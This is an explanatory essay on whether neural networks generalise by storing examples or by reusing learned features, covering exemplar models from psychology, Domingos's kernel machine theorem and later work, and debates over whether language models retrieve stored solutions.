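# Stored examples or reusable features: two accounts of how neural networks generalise

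## What the two accounts say

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on many examples, such as labelled photographs or passages of text with the next word missing, measuring the error in each output, and shifting the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough training, the network also gives good outputs for inputs that were not among its examples. Researchers call this ability generalisation, and they disagree about how it arises.

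Psychologists have the same disagreement about people. In *How do we generalize?*, Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) use "generalisation" for any flexible use of past experience to respond appropriately to something new, whatever the mechanism. In their example, someone bitten by a stranger's German Shepherd becomes anxious around other large dogs but remains comfortable with the neighbour's chihuahua. The person may remember that one dog and compare each new dog with it, or may have learned to associate danger with a property that many dogs share, such as size.

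According to the first account, training leaves a neural network with something equivalent to a store of examples, and the output for a new input depends on which stored examples it resembles. A stored example, or exemplar, is a single training item kept exactly or in recoverable form. According to the second account, training produces detectors for features, and the network handles a new input by combining features it has learned from many examples. A feature is a property, such as an edge, a colour or a topic, that can occur in many different inputs.

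Suppose every object has one of 10 colours, 10 shapes, 10 sizes and 10 positions. There are then 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible objects, but only 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 features. A network trains on 500 of these objects, picked at random, and then receives a red star that was not among them.

Thirty-six objects differ from the star in exactly one property (nine other colours, nine other shapes, and so on), and a random store of 500 will hold about two of them. On the stored-example account, the network's output follows the labels of those two, with some influence from less similar objects. On the feature account, these close neighbours have no special influence. About 50 of the 500 objects were red and about 50 were stars, so the network has plenty of evidence about each property even though this combination is new. Compositional reuse means using the same features in new combinations,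 so that a few features can describe many objects.

Which method works better depends on the task. If the label is a price to which each property contributes a fixed amount, 40 numbers are enough to calculate the price of all 10,000 objects. If every object has an arbitrary name, the 40 features don't help the network name an unfamiliar object, and it has to store each object whole. Many tasks fall in between. For example, red might raise the price of everything except circles. The network then needs a unit for the combination of red and circle, which is called a conjunction.

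### Layers, representations and superposition

One of the simplest networks of the feature kind comes from the psychologists Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower. *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules* (Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley, 1992) describes it as having one input unit for each feature value and one output unit for each category, with a weight on every connection between them. An input unit takes the value 1 if its feature is present and 0 if not. For each category, the network multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. The category with the larger total is the more probable response. After each trial, the weights change in proportion to the error. The network would need 40 input units for the coloured objects.

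Larger networks have many layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the resulting list to the next layer. An input's representation at a layer is the list that the layer produces for it. Training changes these lists so that the distances between them come to reflect what matters for the task, and the results are called learned representations. For example, two photographs of the same dog in different light may share few pixel values but have representations that are close together in a later layer. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, using either raw pixels or a learned representation. A kernel machine makes predictions from a weighted sum of an input's similarities to training examples.

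The 1,000 numbers produced by a layer with 1,000 units can be pictured as a direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Only 1,000 directions in that space can be exactly at right angles to one another, but a great many more can be nearly so. Two directions picked at random typically overlap by about 3 per cent. A network can therefore give separate directions to more items than it has dimensions, although the items interfere slightly when several are active at once. This is called superposition, and it does not by itself favour either account, because the items may be features or whole examples.

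### The exemplar model

The stored-example account has its most exact form in the psychology of categorisation. According to Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, people judge a new item only by the individual items they remember. The probability that a person puts item x in category A is the summed similarity of x to the stored members of A, divided by its summed similarity to all stored members:

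P(A | x) = Σ s(x, a) / [Σ s(x, a) + Σ s(x, b)]

Here a runs over the stored members of A, b over those of B, and s is similarity, which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they differ more. Robert Nosofsky later gave s a geometric reading. In the simplest version that Nosofsky and colleagues set out, each item is a point in a space whose dimensions are properties such as colour and size, the distance between two items is a weighted sum of their differences, and similarity falls exponentially with distance:

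d(x, a) = Σ αₘ |xₘ − aₘ|, and s(x, a) = exp(−κ d(x, a))

The number αₘ is the attention the person gives to dimension m, and κ is a general sensitivity. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each mismatching property multiplies the similarity by its own factor between 0 and 1. Medin and Schaffer had proposed this rule in 1978.

Their own illustration has two categories of three items each, and every item has four properties with two possible values. In the version below, the values are red or blue, triangle or circle, large or small, and left or right. The new item is a small blue triangle on the left, and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.30 (a distance of about 1.2 per mismatch).

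| Stored item | Category | Mismatches with the new item | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red triangle, left | A | 2 | 0.09 |
| Large red triangle, right | A | 3 | 0.027 |
| Small blue circle, left | A | 1 | 0.30 |
| Small blue circle, right | B | 2 | 0.09 |
| Large blue circle, left | B | 2 | 0.09 |
| Small red triangle, right | B | 2 | 0.09 |

The similarities to A add up to 0.417 and those to B add up to 0.27, so the probability of A is 0.417 / 0.687, or 61 per cent. A model that adds up evidence from separate features, with equal weights, predicts 50/50 instead. Red, triangle, large and left each occur in two of the three members of A and one of the three members of B, so each counts towards A, and their opposites count equally towards B. The new item has two properties that count towards A and two that count towards B, so the evidence is balanced.

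Multiplying similarities across features, rather than adding them, lets close neighbours dominate. One stored item with a single mismatch and another with three together contribute 0.30 + 0.027 = 0.327, while two items that each have two mismatches contribute only 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, although the average number of mismatches is the same. Medin and Schaffer give the example of a mannequin, which resembles a human being in many respects, but a single difference is enough to exclude it from the category. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, their model fitted people's choices better than the additive models did.

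In the stored-example account, people may store incomplete information about each example. A new item acts as a cue that tends to bring back similar examples, so people don't have to go through every one. For instance, someone testing the idea that red cards belong in category A may remember almost nothing about the cards' shapes.

The exemplar model relies on features because its attention weights attach to colour, shape, size and position, and the items must be divided into those properties before the model can measure any distance. Changing the weights can also reverse the classification of a new item, even when the six stored items stay the same. Suppose a mismatch in shape reduces similarity to zero and other mismatches have no effect. The new item then matches two triangles in A and one in B, so the probability of A is 67 per cent. If all the attention shifts to colour, the probability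 drops to 33 per cent, since A has one blue member and B has two. The difference comes entirely from the choice of relevant features. In a psychology experiment the researcher designs these features, but even a neural network that did compare inputs with stored examples would first have to learn them in training.

### Storage, matching and recombination

The dispute conflates three questions that can have separate answers: what the system stores, how it matches an input against what it has stored, and which units it can combine in new ways.

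Whole examples and separate features are the two ends of a range of things a system can store. It may also store a prototype, which is an average of many examples. Stored examples and prototypes are both templates, meaning stored patterns that a system matches against an input as a whole. Systems that store examples can also differ in how much each example counts. In the 1978 formula every example counts equally, which led to a wrong prediction in experiments that Nosofsky and colleagues review. Category A came up on a quarter of the trials and B on three quarters, and one feature appeared in 60 per cent of A's items and 20 per cent of B's. Since 0.25 × 0.6 equals 0.75 × 0.2, that feature on its own makes the two categories equally likely. People nevertheless judged A substantially more likely, whereas the formula can give A at most 50 per cent. Gluck and Bower's feature network, which learns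 from its errors, predicted the bias. Nosofsky and colleagues then tested a hybrid that stores examples but learns from errors how strongly to connect each one to each category. Of the models they compared, only the hybrid reproduced all the main patterns in two new experiments.

Matching is harder for photographs than for the coloured objects. Each object's description has four labelled slots, so colour is always compared with colour and shape with shape. A photograph has no such slots, so before a system can compare a picture of a dog with a stored picture of another dog, it has to work out which parts of the two pictures correspond. This step is called registration.

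The question about recombination is how many features the network treats as a unit. The 40 single features can form 600 pairs, such as red with star, and 4,000 triples, as well as the 10,000 whole objects. Gluck and Bower proposed a second network with input units for pairs and triples as well as single features. A network that relies on single features can treat a red star correctly if it has been trained on red things and on stars, whereas one that relies on pairs must have been trained on red stars, though not ones with the same size and position. Researchers test this with new-combination tests, in which every part appeared in training but never together with all the others.

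A system could combine elements of both accounts. It could store exact copies of small fragments, as in the stored-example account, and still recombine them as freely as the feature account requires. Evidence that a network has memorised something therefore does not establish the size of the memorised units, and a network that recombines parts may be using either copies or learned abstractions.

### Why behaviour alone rarely decides

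Psychologists met the same difficulty in a related dispute over whether people categorise by rules or by similarity. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, distinguish the two by how a system uses what it has stored. The system may match a new item to a stored one strictly, so that a condition either holds or fails, or partially, so that it holds to a degree. The stored item may be as specific as the new one or more abstract. Applying the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" is a strict match to an abstraction, since the rule ignores the animal's other properties. Calling an animal a dog because the most similar animal in memory was a dog is a partial match to something equally specific.

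| | Stored item as specific as the input | Stored item more abstract than the input |
|---|---|---|
| Partial match | Similarity to stored examples | Some prototype theories: a list of typical properties, enough of which must be present |
| Strict match | A memory bank, which recognises exact repeats only | A rule |

The same information can serve as a rule or as a stored case, depending on what it is applied to. Someone who knows that monkeys like bananas can apply this as a rule to a particular monkey, or use it as a stored case to infer that gorillas probably like bananas too. So finding an abstract representation in a person or a network does not show that the system uses rules, because a system can also compare abstract representations by similarity.

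Different mechanisms can also give identical answers. For example, a rule might classify an animal as a "builder" if it has at least two of three properties, which are long legs, an angular body and spots. Comparing each animal with a prototype that has all three properties, and requiring at least two matches, sorts animals in the same way. So does a network with a single layer of weights and a threshold. Hahn and Chater count the first as a rule, the second as similarity and the third as neither, but no list of inputs and outputs could show which one was in use.

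More than once, results that seemed to favour one account have turned out to fit the other too. People often classify a category's average pattern, which they have never seen, about as well as the patterns they trained on, and over several days they forget the training patterns faster than the average one. Both findings seemed to show that people form a prototype, but Medin and Schaffer showed that a store of examples predicts them too. The average pattern usually has many close neighbours in its own category and few in the other, so people still classify it fairly well as their memories blur. Nosofsky and Johansen later used stored examples to explain a range of results that others had attributed to rules or prototypes, by assuming that similarity shifts with attention. This flexibility lets the exemplar model explain many results, but it also weakens the model as a hypothesis. Hahn and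 Chater observe that a similarity theory's predictions depend almost entirely on which similarities it assumes, just as a rule theory's depend on its rules.

The exemplar formula can fit a learner's behaviour well even if the learner stores no exemplars. *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory* (Ashby and Rosedahl, 2017) describes a model of category learning in the brain that keeps no record of individual items. It has a fixed array of sensory units, each of which responds most to one stimulus and less to others the more they differ from it. Training changes only the strength of the connections from these units to the cells that drive the response. Under suitable assumptions, the model's predictions are mathematically identical to those of exemplar theory, because each connection strength is a running sum over past stimuli.

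Hahn and Chater placed networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight affects the error, outside their scheme. Such a network passes activity from input to output without storing past inputs or checking how well a new input matches its weights. Similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, but this doesn't mean the network computes similarity, just as water doesn't compute similarity when similar rocks make similar splashes. Theorems published since then show that some trained networks can be written as weighted sums of similarities to their training examples, which reopens the question of whether a network with no visible store of examples can still be equivalent to one.

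Mechanisms that agree on every answer can still differ in how they learn, how easy they are to modify and how they behave under noise. Hahn and Chater concluded that no single behavioural test can distinguish rules from similarity, though several tests that support the same account may be persuasive. With an artificial network, researchers can also inspect every weight, remove training examples and retrain it.

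## The case that training leaves a weighted store of examples

For some models, a set of feature weights and a weighted store of examples are two descriptions of the same thing, since they give the same output for every input. The simplest is a linear model, such as Gluck and Bower's feature network, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose each input is two numbers recording whether an object has property 1 and property 2. Training on (1, 0) with the answer 2 and on (0, 1) with the answer 3 gives the model the weights (2, 3). For the new input (1, 1), it outputs 2 + 3 = 5.

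A kernel machine can get the same answer from the two examples. Its kernel is the dot product, which multiplies the corresponding numbers of two inputs and adds up the products. The dot product of (1, 1) with each training example is 1. If the examples have coefficients 2 and 3, the weighted sum of similarities is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5.

The two forms agree because of how training works. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In a linear model, that direction is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, they end as such a sum, w = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …, and the output for a query x is a₁(x₁ · x) + a₂(x₂ · x) + ….

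The coefficients can differ from the answers, and they can be negative. Suppose the model trains instead on (1, 1), with the answer 5, and on (1, 0), with the answer 2. The weights are again (2, 3), which equals 3 × (1, 1) − 1 × (1, 0). The query (0, 1) has a similarity of 1 to the first example and 0 to the second, so the kernel machine outputs 3 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 3. This is the correct value for property 2, although that property never occurred on its own in training.

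Whether a kernel machine behaves as the stored-example account predicts depends on its kernel. Suppose a machine stores 500 of the coloured objects with their prices. Each object is described by 40 ones and zeros that record its properties, and each property adds a fixed amount to the price. If the kernel is the dot product, which is the number of properties two objects share, every red object and every star contributes to the output for a new red star, and the machine arrives at the same price as a model with 40 feature weights. If the machine uses the exemplar model's steep kernel instead, the closest neighbours dominate, as the stored-example account predicts.

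### From gradient descent to a sum over examples

In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), Pedro Domingos extended the result from linear models to any model whose outputs vary smoothly with its weights, including deep networks. He proved it by tracking how the output for a single query x changes as the network trains on other inputs.

Let y be the output for the query and yᵢ the output for training example xᵢ. The loss L measures the error, summed over the training examples, and L′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with yᵢ. With squared error, L′ᵢ is proportional to yᵢ minus the correct answer, so it is negative when yᵢ is too low.

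Each training step changes every weight wⱼ by −ε ∂L/∂wⱼ, where ε is the step size, or learning rate. As ε shrinks to zero, the steps merge into a smooth path, known as gradient flow:

dwⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂wⱼ

The output for the query moves along with the weights. By the chain rule, its rate of change is a sum over all the weights, in which each term multiplies the output's sensitivity to a weight by the speed at which that weight is moving:

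dy/dt = Σⱼ (∂y/∂wⱼ)(dwⱼ/dt) = −Σⱼ (∂y/∂wⱼ)(∂L/∂wⱼ)

The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs for the training examples, so a second use of the chain rule gives ∂L/∂wⱼ = Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ. Substituting this and changing the order of the sums gives

dy/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂y/∂wⱼ)(∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ)

Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. It is the dot product of two gradients, one for the query and one for the training example. Each gradient is a list of how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. The kernel is large when the outputs for the query and the example depend on the same weights in the same way. Correcting the output for the example then also shifts the output for the query.

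Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

y(final) = y(start) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

The last step introduces the path kernel, K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, which is the similarity between the query and the example accumulated over training. Multiplying and dividing each term by the path kernel turns the result into the form of a kernel machine:

y(final) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where aᵢ = −∫ L′ᵢ Kₜ dt / ∫ Kₜ dt and b = y(start)

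The coefficient aᵢ is an average of −L′ᵢ over training, weighted by how similar the example and the query were at each moment. Examples that the network kept getting wrong therefore have large coefficients. In a linear model, the tangent kernel is the dot product of the inputs throughout training, so the formula reduces to the opening example.

### Weights as a superposition of examples

When a network is trained by gradient descent, its final weights are its starting weights plus a contribution from each example at each moment of training. Domingos therefore describes the weights of a deep network as a superposition of the training examples, each represented by the gradient of the network's output for that example. Running the network compares the input with all the training examples at once, and the time this takes does not depend on the number of examples.

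This is a strong form of the stored-example account, although the network keeps no list of examples and does not compare raw inputs. Two images can have very different pixels and still have similar gradients. In Domingos's example, the peaks of a sine wave can be any distance apart along the axis but are close together in gradient space.

Domingos also doubts the usual explanation of deep learning's success, which is that it discovers new representations. In his view, the features are the gradients of a function that the designer chose in advance, and gradient descent only selects among them. The designer builds knowledge about the task into the architecture. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small detectors at every position in an image, which gives it a kernel that tolerates shifts in position.

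Networks that generalise well often appear to memorise and replay whole training examples, and their performance can fall quickly as inputs move away from the nearest one. Both familiar observations fit this account. Domingos points out that kernel methods do the same in high-dimensional spaces.

### Coefficients, training paths and step sizes

In an ordinary kernel machine the coefficients are constants, but in the theorem they depend on the query, because each aᵢ is an average weighted by similarity to x. This difference matters a good deal, though Domingos acknowledges it only as a minor one. Almost any function has this form if the coefficients can vary freely with the query, since one could pick a single training example and choose its coefficient for each query so that the coefficient times the kernel gives the right output. The theorem is therefore informative only because of its formula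 for the coefficients, which depends on the whole course of training. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find these coefficients difficult to interpret and prefer to stop at an earlier line of the proof. They argue that the derivation really shows that the network's rate of change at each instant is exactly a kernel machine.

A term in the sum also does not measure how the output would change if that example were left out of training. When the linear model trained on (1, 1) and (1, 0), the query (0, 1) had no similarity to (1, 0), so that example's term in the output of 3 was zero. Training on (1, 1) alone would have produced the weights (2.5, 2.5) and the answer 2.5. The example (1, 0) therefore affected the output only by changing the coefficient of (1, 1).

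The path kernel raises a larger problem for the claim about representations. Nobody can compute it until the network has trained, because it depends on the weights at every moment of training, and the training data determined how those weights changed. The gradients are predefined only in the sense that the architecture fixes a formula for them. Their values change with the weights, and so do the features the network uses to compare inputs. Choosing among all the features an architecture can express is hard to distinguish from learning a representation.

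The proof also assumes infinitely small steps. Domingos considers this a good approximation because learning rates are usually small, around 0.001. Courtois and colleagues derived a version for finite steps, with an error term on the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. In their first experiment, with 10,000 steps of size 0.01, that sum is 1, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee a close match.

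Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the error term. During one training step, the weights move in a straight line. The step uses the training examples' gradients at its starting point, so Bell and colleagues hold those gradients fixed. They average the query's gradient along the line, which gives the exact change in the output for a step of any size. Adding up these changes gives a sum of kernel machines, one for each step.

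These kernel machines merge into a single one if L′ᵢ stays constant throughout training. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, meets this condition if the logarithm counts as part of the network. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it becomes minus the network's output for that class, and L′ᵢ is always −1. The size of the error then affects the kernel instead of the coefficients, because the gradient of the log-probability shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. The kernel machines don't merge in this way for squared error. Merging also requires a network that starts with the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues arranged by setting the last layer's weights to zero, and a kernel that treats training inputs differently from all other inputs.

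In a test with three classes of data points in 100 dimensions, the exact kernel reproduced a small network's outputs to within the computer's rounding error. For a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a close match required 200 points along each training step. With only one point per step, as in earlier approximations, the kernel's predictions clearly differed from the network's.

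Practical training also uses random subsets of the data and more complex updates than plain gradient descent. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, proved versions of the theorem for stochastic gradient descent and three common variants, including the widely used optimiser Adam. In these versions, momentum carries past corrections forward with decaying strength, and adaptive methods rescale the directions along which gradients are compared. The formulas describe the network's expected output, averaged over the random choice of data, with an error that shrinks with the learning rate. They also assume a smooth network, so they apply to networks with the popular ReLU units, whose response has a kink at zero, only within regions where no unit switches on or off. Within these limits, a network's expected output can be written approximately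 as a weighted sum over training examples for most of the ways people train networks.

The kernel in the exact version looks no more like a measure of resemblance to stored cases. Bell and colleagues plotted how much each training point contributed to a prediction and found that the kernel values did not follow ordinary distance from the query. In most directions, the kernel gave higher values and greater confidence further from the training data. They interpret this to mean that the network mostly fits a transformation of the input space, using a wide range of data, and then does only a trivial calculation on the transformed input. This interpretation is closer to the feature account than to the one Domingos favours, although it rests on nearly the same equation as his.

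### The dispute over extrapolation

If a network only compares inputs with its training examples, it might fail on inputs that are very different from those examples. Courtois and colleagues tested this by having a network fill in a shape from its outline. A simple algorithm for this task scans each row from left to right and counts the outline pixels. A point is inside the shape if the count so far is odd. A deep enough network can carry out this algorithm, so the experiment tests whether the network learns it during training.

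Courtois and colleagues trained a U-Net, a network that processes an image at several resolutions, on 10,000 images. Its predicted shapes overlapped with the correct ones by 99.8 per cent (the shared area divided by the combined area), and it completed some difficult unseen shapes perfectly. On a more intricate shape, the overlap fell to 51 per cent. The U-Net had evidently not learned the general algorithm, and the researchers took this as support for the kernel interpretation.

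Their other experiments make that inference doubtful. They designed a network for a one-dimensional version of the problem and trained it on 10,000 rows of 128 positions, each with 10 outline points, out of roughly 10¹⁴ possible rows. When its layers were wide enough, the network learned the correct algorithm. On rows with 20 outline points instead of 10, its error was about one in ten million. Narrower versions failed unless they started very close to the solution, and a slight change to the architecture also made the network fail.

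In a simpler task, a small network received rows of 64 positions, two of them marked, and had to classify whether the middle position lay between the two marks. After training on 1,024 rows, it classified all 2,016 possible rows correctly, even though a row's nearest training row by ordinary distance often has a different label. Under the network's kernel, two rows were most similar when they shared exactly one marked position. With more than two marks, plain gradient descent no longer gave accurate results outside the training set, but switching to Adam fixed this.

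Courtois and colleagues conclude that a network learns only by similarity and has no guarantee of extrapolating. There is no guarantee, but the theorem does not imply that extrapolation must fail. The linear model in the opening example is exactly a kernel machine, and it gives the correct answer of 50 for the input (10, 10), far outside its training data. Its similarity measure is the dot product, which is 10 between (10, 10) and (1, 0) but only 1 between (1, 0) and itself. Extrapolation breaks down near the edge of the data for kernels that fall with distance, but the proof does not require a path kernel to fall with distance.

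Guo and colleagues explain more specifically why networks fail. Every correction during training is a combination of the training examples' gradients, so training cannot adjust any aspect of the output that depends on directions those gradients don't cover. They demonstrate this with a network with six hidden units that learns the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each unit switches on only above a certain threshold. If one threshold starts at 2, no training input activates that unit, so its weights never change. For inputs above 2, the unit switches on and adds an untrained amount to the output. When all six thresholds start at 1, every unit is trained and the test error is lower.

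The same researchers trained a network on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and examined the gradients it produced for all ten digits. The five trained digits formed separate clusters, but the digits from 5 to 9 did not. A network trained on all ten handwritten digits also did poorly on some printed digits, and it was more accurate on those whose gradients resembled the gradients of the training images. These results fit the kernel account, but they would be equally expected if the network had learned features that distinguish 0 to 4 and are of little use for other digits.

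### Fixed and changing kernels

The claim that networks do not learn representations is correct for one kind of training, called lazy training. When a network is extremely wide, and its starting weights and learning rate are suitably scaled, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data. The tangent kernel Kₜ then stays close to the one given by the architecture and the random starting weights. Because Kₜ hardly changes, it comes outside the integral in the theorem, and the coefficients no longer depend on the query. The network becomes an ordinary kernel machine and learns only how much weight to give each example.

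A very small network can show both kinds of training. Suppose a hidden unit computes h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the output is vh. The tangent kernel of this network for two inputs x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = hh′ + v²(x · x′)

where h′ is the hidden unit's value for x′. Suppose w₁ and w₂ start at 0, v starts at 1, and the network trains on (1, 0) with the answer 2 and on (0, 1) with the answer 0, so that only property 1 matters. Before training, the kernel gives both properties a weight of 1. Gradient flow increases v² and w₁² by equal amounts until vw₁ = 2, which happens at about v² = 2.56 and w₁² = 1.56. The kernel now gives property 1 a weight of 4.12 and property 2 a weight of 2.56. If the network later received a correction on (1, 1), the output for property 1 would shift 1.6 times as much as the output for property 2. The network has learned which feature is relevant, and that knowledge is in the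 kernel.

If v starts at 10 instead, w₁ only has to reach 0.2 to produce the correct answers, and the kernel's weights end at 100.08 and 100.04. The network fits the same two examples, but its measure of similarity barely changes.

Calder's short study *Gradient Kernel Regression* (2021) provides the strongest evidence that a fixed kernel can be enough. It used kernels from networks at every stage of training, including before training began. The first task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, with 1,000 training images, of which 100 served as the stored examples. The kernel from the random starting weights reached 99 per cent accuracy, the same as the trained network at its best. In a second task, separating photographs of birds and cats, the kernel from the untrained layers did better than any kernel taken later in training.

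Neither task rules out a role for learned features. Distinguishing a 1 from a 7 is easy. The bird and cat classifier consisted of new layers on top of ResNet-50, a large network already trained on different images. Calder computed the kernel from the new layers only, so their random weights operated on features that ResNet-50 had already learned.

Guo and colleagues cite evidence that leading networks substantially outperform kernels based on random weights, and their own experiments show that kernels change during training. In one experiment, a network had to separate points on a circle from points inside a slightly smaller disc. A point's 100 nearest neighbours by ordinary distance came from both classes, but its nearest neighbours by the network's kernel came increasingly from its own class as training went on. In small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits and on colour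 photographs, the kernel similarities were mixed at the start, but after training they were high within each class and close to zero between classes.

The amount of change may depend on how hard the task is. Courtois and colleagues used a much smaller disc, which left a wide gap between the classes, and the nearest neighbours according to their trained network were similar to the nearest neighbours by ordinary distance.

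The theorem holds whether or not the kernel changes. Guo and colleagues describe the result as a memory in feature space, where the network retrieves and combines information from training examples, but they also find that training determines that space. If the kernel is fixed, its measure of similarity can be specified without any data, and the limits of that measure would also apply to new combinations of familiar parts. If the kernel changes, the training examples determine both the coefficients and the measure of similarity.

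### Kernel machines that learn their features

A kernel machine can learn its features too. For example, if training adjusts the exemplar model's attention weights to reduce the error, the model still stores every example but also learns which properties matter.

An experiment by Guo and colleagues shows why a kernel machine needs a learned measure of similarity. They trained a standard kernel machine, whose similarity falls equally fast with distance in every direction, to separate a circle from the disc inside it, and it did well. When they replaced the circle with a narrow ellipse, 100x₁² + x₂² = 1, the boundary it found was less accurate. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 turns the ellipse back into a circle, so a kernel machine that learned to give that coordinate ten times the weight would be solving the easier problem again. A simple linear classifier that used the gradients of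 a trained network as its features closely matched the ellipse's boundary, because the network had already learned a suitable measure of similarity.

Bell and colleagues hope to use this more widely, by having networks construct kernels for data on which hand-designed kernels perform poorly. Such a system would store its training examples explicitly but depend on learned features for its accuracy. Neither an explicit store of examples nor a network's kernel form is therefore evidence against feature learning.

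The theorem establishes that training examples can account for everything a network adds to its initial output, and that its weights can hold their combined influence. It does not determine how that influence is distributed among the examples. The output for a red star could come mainly from two nearly identical objects, or from small contributions by every red object and every star, and both cases satisfy the same equation. To distinguish them, researchers must measure a particular network's kernel and check whether a few training examples dominate its outputs.

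## The case that language models retrieve stored solutions

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. It answers a prompt (the text a user supplies) by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. Several critics think that these models work mainly by retrieval. Domingos argued from the mathematics of training that networks store examples. These critics argue instead from the tasks on which language models succeed and fail, and most of them think that a model stores ways of solving problems, which can apply to inputs that look quite unlike any training example.

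### Programs with open slots

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras, holds the best-known version of this view. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2024 interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he describes a language model as a large interpolative memory with a "bank of solution programs", which are procedures that turn an input into an output. The model fetches a program based on the prompt, then applies it to the details in the prompt.

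Patel challenged Chollet with a school mathematics problem. In a class of 30 students, one-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11. How many are none of these ages? The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. Patel thought a model must reason to get there, because it has to handle fractions and combine several calculations. Chollet replied that it only needs to recognise a familiar type of problem, put the new numbers into a stored template and run it. He was willing to call this reasoning, but he distinguished it from building a new program out of pieces of old ones when no stored template fits. Someone who knows only the four operations of arithmetic would be building a new program if they worked out, untaught, how to solve ax + b = c. Chollet thought that language models on their own could only apply stored templates.

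A program with open slots differs from a stored example because it leaves out the details of the problems it was learned from. The program for the classroom problem, for instance, works for any class size and any set of fractions. In Hahn and Chater's scheme, it is more abstract than the input, and using it is closer to following a rule than to comparing cases. The feature account also holds that networks extract what many examples have in common. The disagreement is about whether a network can then combine the pieces in ways that did not occur in training. Chollet accepts that combining pieces in new ways also requires memory, because the pieces must be stored first.

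Retrieval is "interpolative" in Chollet's account because programs are points in a continuous space, and a prompt can lead to a point between them. If someone asks for a pirate-style explanation of how to sort a list in Python, the model retrieves the sorting method and a program for the style. Replacing "pirate" with "buccaneer" leads to almost the same point. But the model has combined two stored items in this example, and the pairing may be new, so the retrieval account needs to explain why models can combine some stored items and not others.

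One of Chollet's examples suggests a more rigid kind of storage. For some months after ChatGPT's release, it answered that 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, which would be correct for the familiar trick question about one kilo of each. A program with slots for the two weights would have given the right answer, so the model had probably stored the question and its answer as a unit. Developers later corrected the error, and Chollet attributes such corrections to patches for individual cases. The example shows that a model can retrieve an answer whole, but it doesn't establish how the model handles the classroom problem.

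### Template problems and rare tasks

Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, describes what a model stores in two ways. The first is a set of separate points in the space of possible problems, each a problem whose solution appears in the training data, together with their immediate neighbourhoods. This is close to the exemplar model, because the stored unit is a whole solved problem and success depends on being near one. The second is a collection of templates that grows with each generation of models. A model takes the template closest to its problem and fills in the details. Ruthenis compares this to covering an irregular shape with paper cutouts. A larger collection of cutouts gives a better fit, but a person with a pencil can colour in any shape directly.

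The main evidence is how uneven the models' abilities are. According to Ruthenis, a model may do one task extremely well and fail at another so similar that anyone who could do the first could do the second. Models struggle with long projects because the state of the work becomes ever more complicated to describe with the templates they began with. When Ruthenis wrote this in March 2025, programming agents broke down on complex code, and agents playing games got stuck in loops.

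Some of these observations are out of date. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol has completed Pokémon FireRed and solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. A model can't retrieve a solution that nobody has found. If OpenAI's claim is correct, a model's competence extends beyond the neighbourhoods of problems with solutions in the training data, unless those neighbourhoods are much larger than Ruthenis supposed. The template version fits this result better, since a new proof may consist of familiar steps. Ruthenis had also said in advance that the other predictions might no longer hold if language models came to solve mathematics.

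*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished note from 2026, claims that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. If so, the rarity of a task should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. For example, a typical person might be slightly better at chess than at a version with altered rules, while a typical language model would be far better at ordinary chess.

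The note allows one exception, for a rare task that splits into common ones. Few people have ever asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but a model can answer each half separately. The note also uses this to explain why models do worse on tasks that take people a long time. If each step in a task has a 2 per cent chance of being too rare for the model, a five-step task has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such step, but a 50-step task has only a 36 per cent chance.

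Splitting a task into parts is already a form of compositional reuse, with whole subtasks as the units. The retrieval theory can therefore explain almost any success if its supporters divide the task finely enough, and the exemplar model is flexible in the same way. To make the theory testable, its supporters must specify a measure of similarity and a list of permitted units before anyone sees the results. The altered game of chess comes closest to such a test, because the pieces and the board are familiar and only the combination of rules is new.

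### A lookup table of circuits

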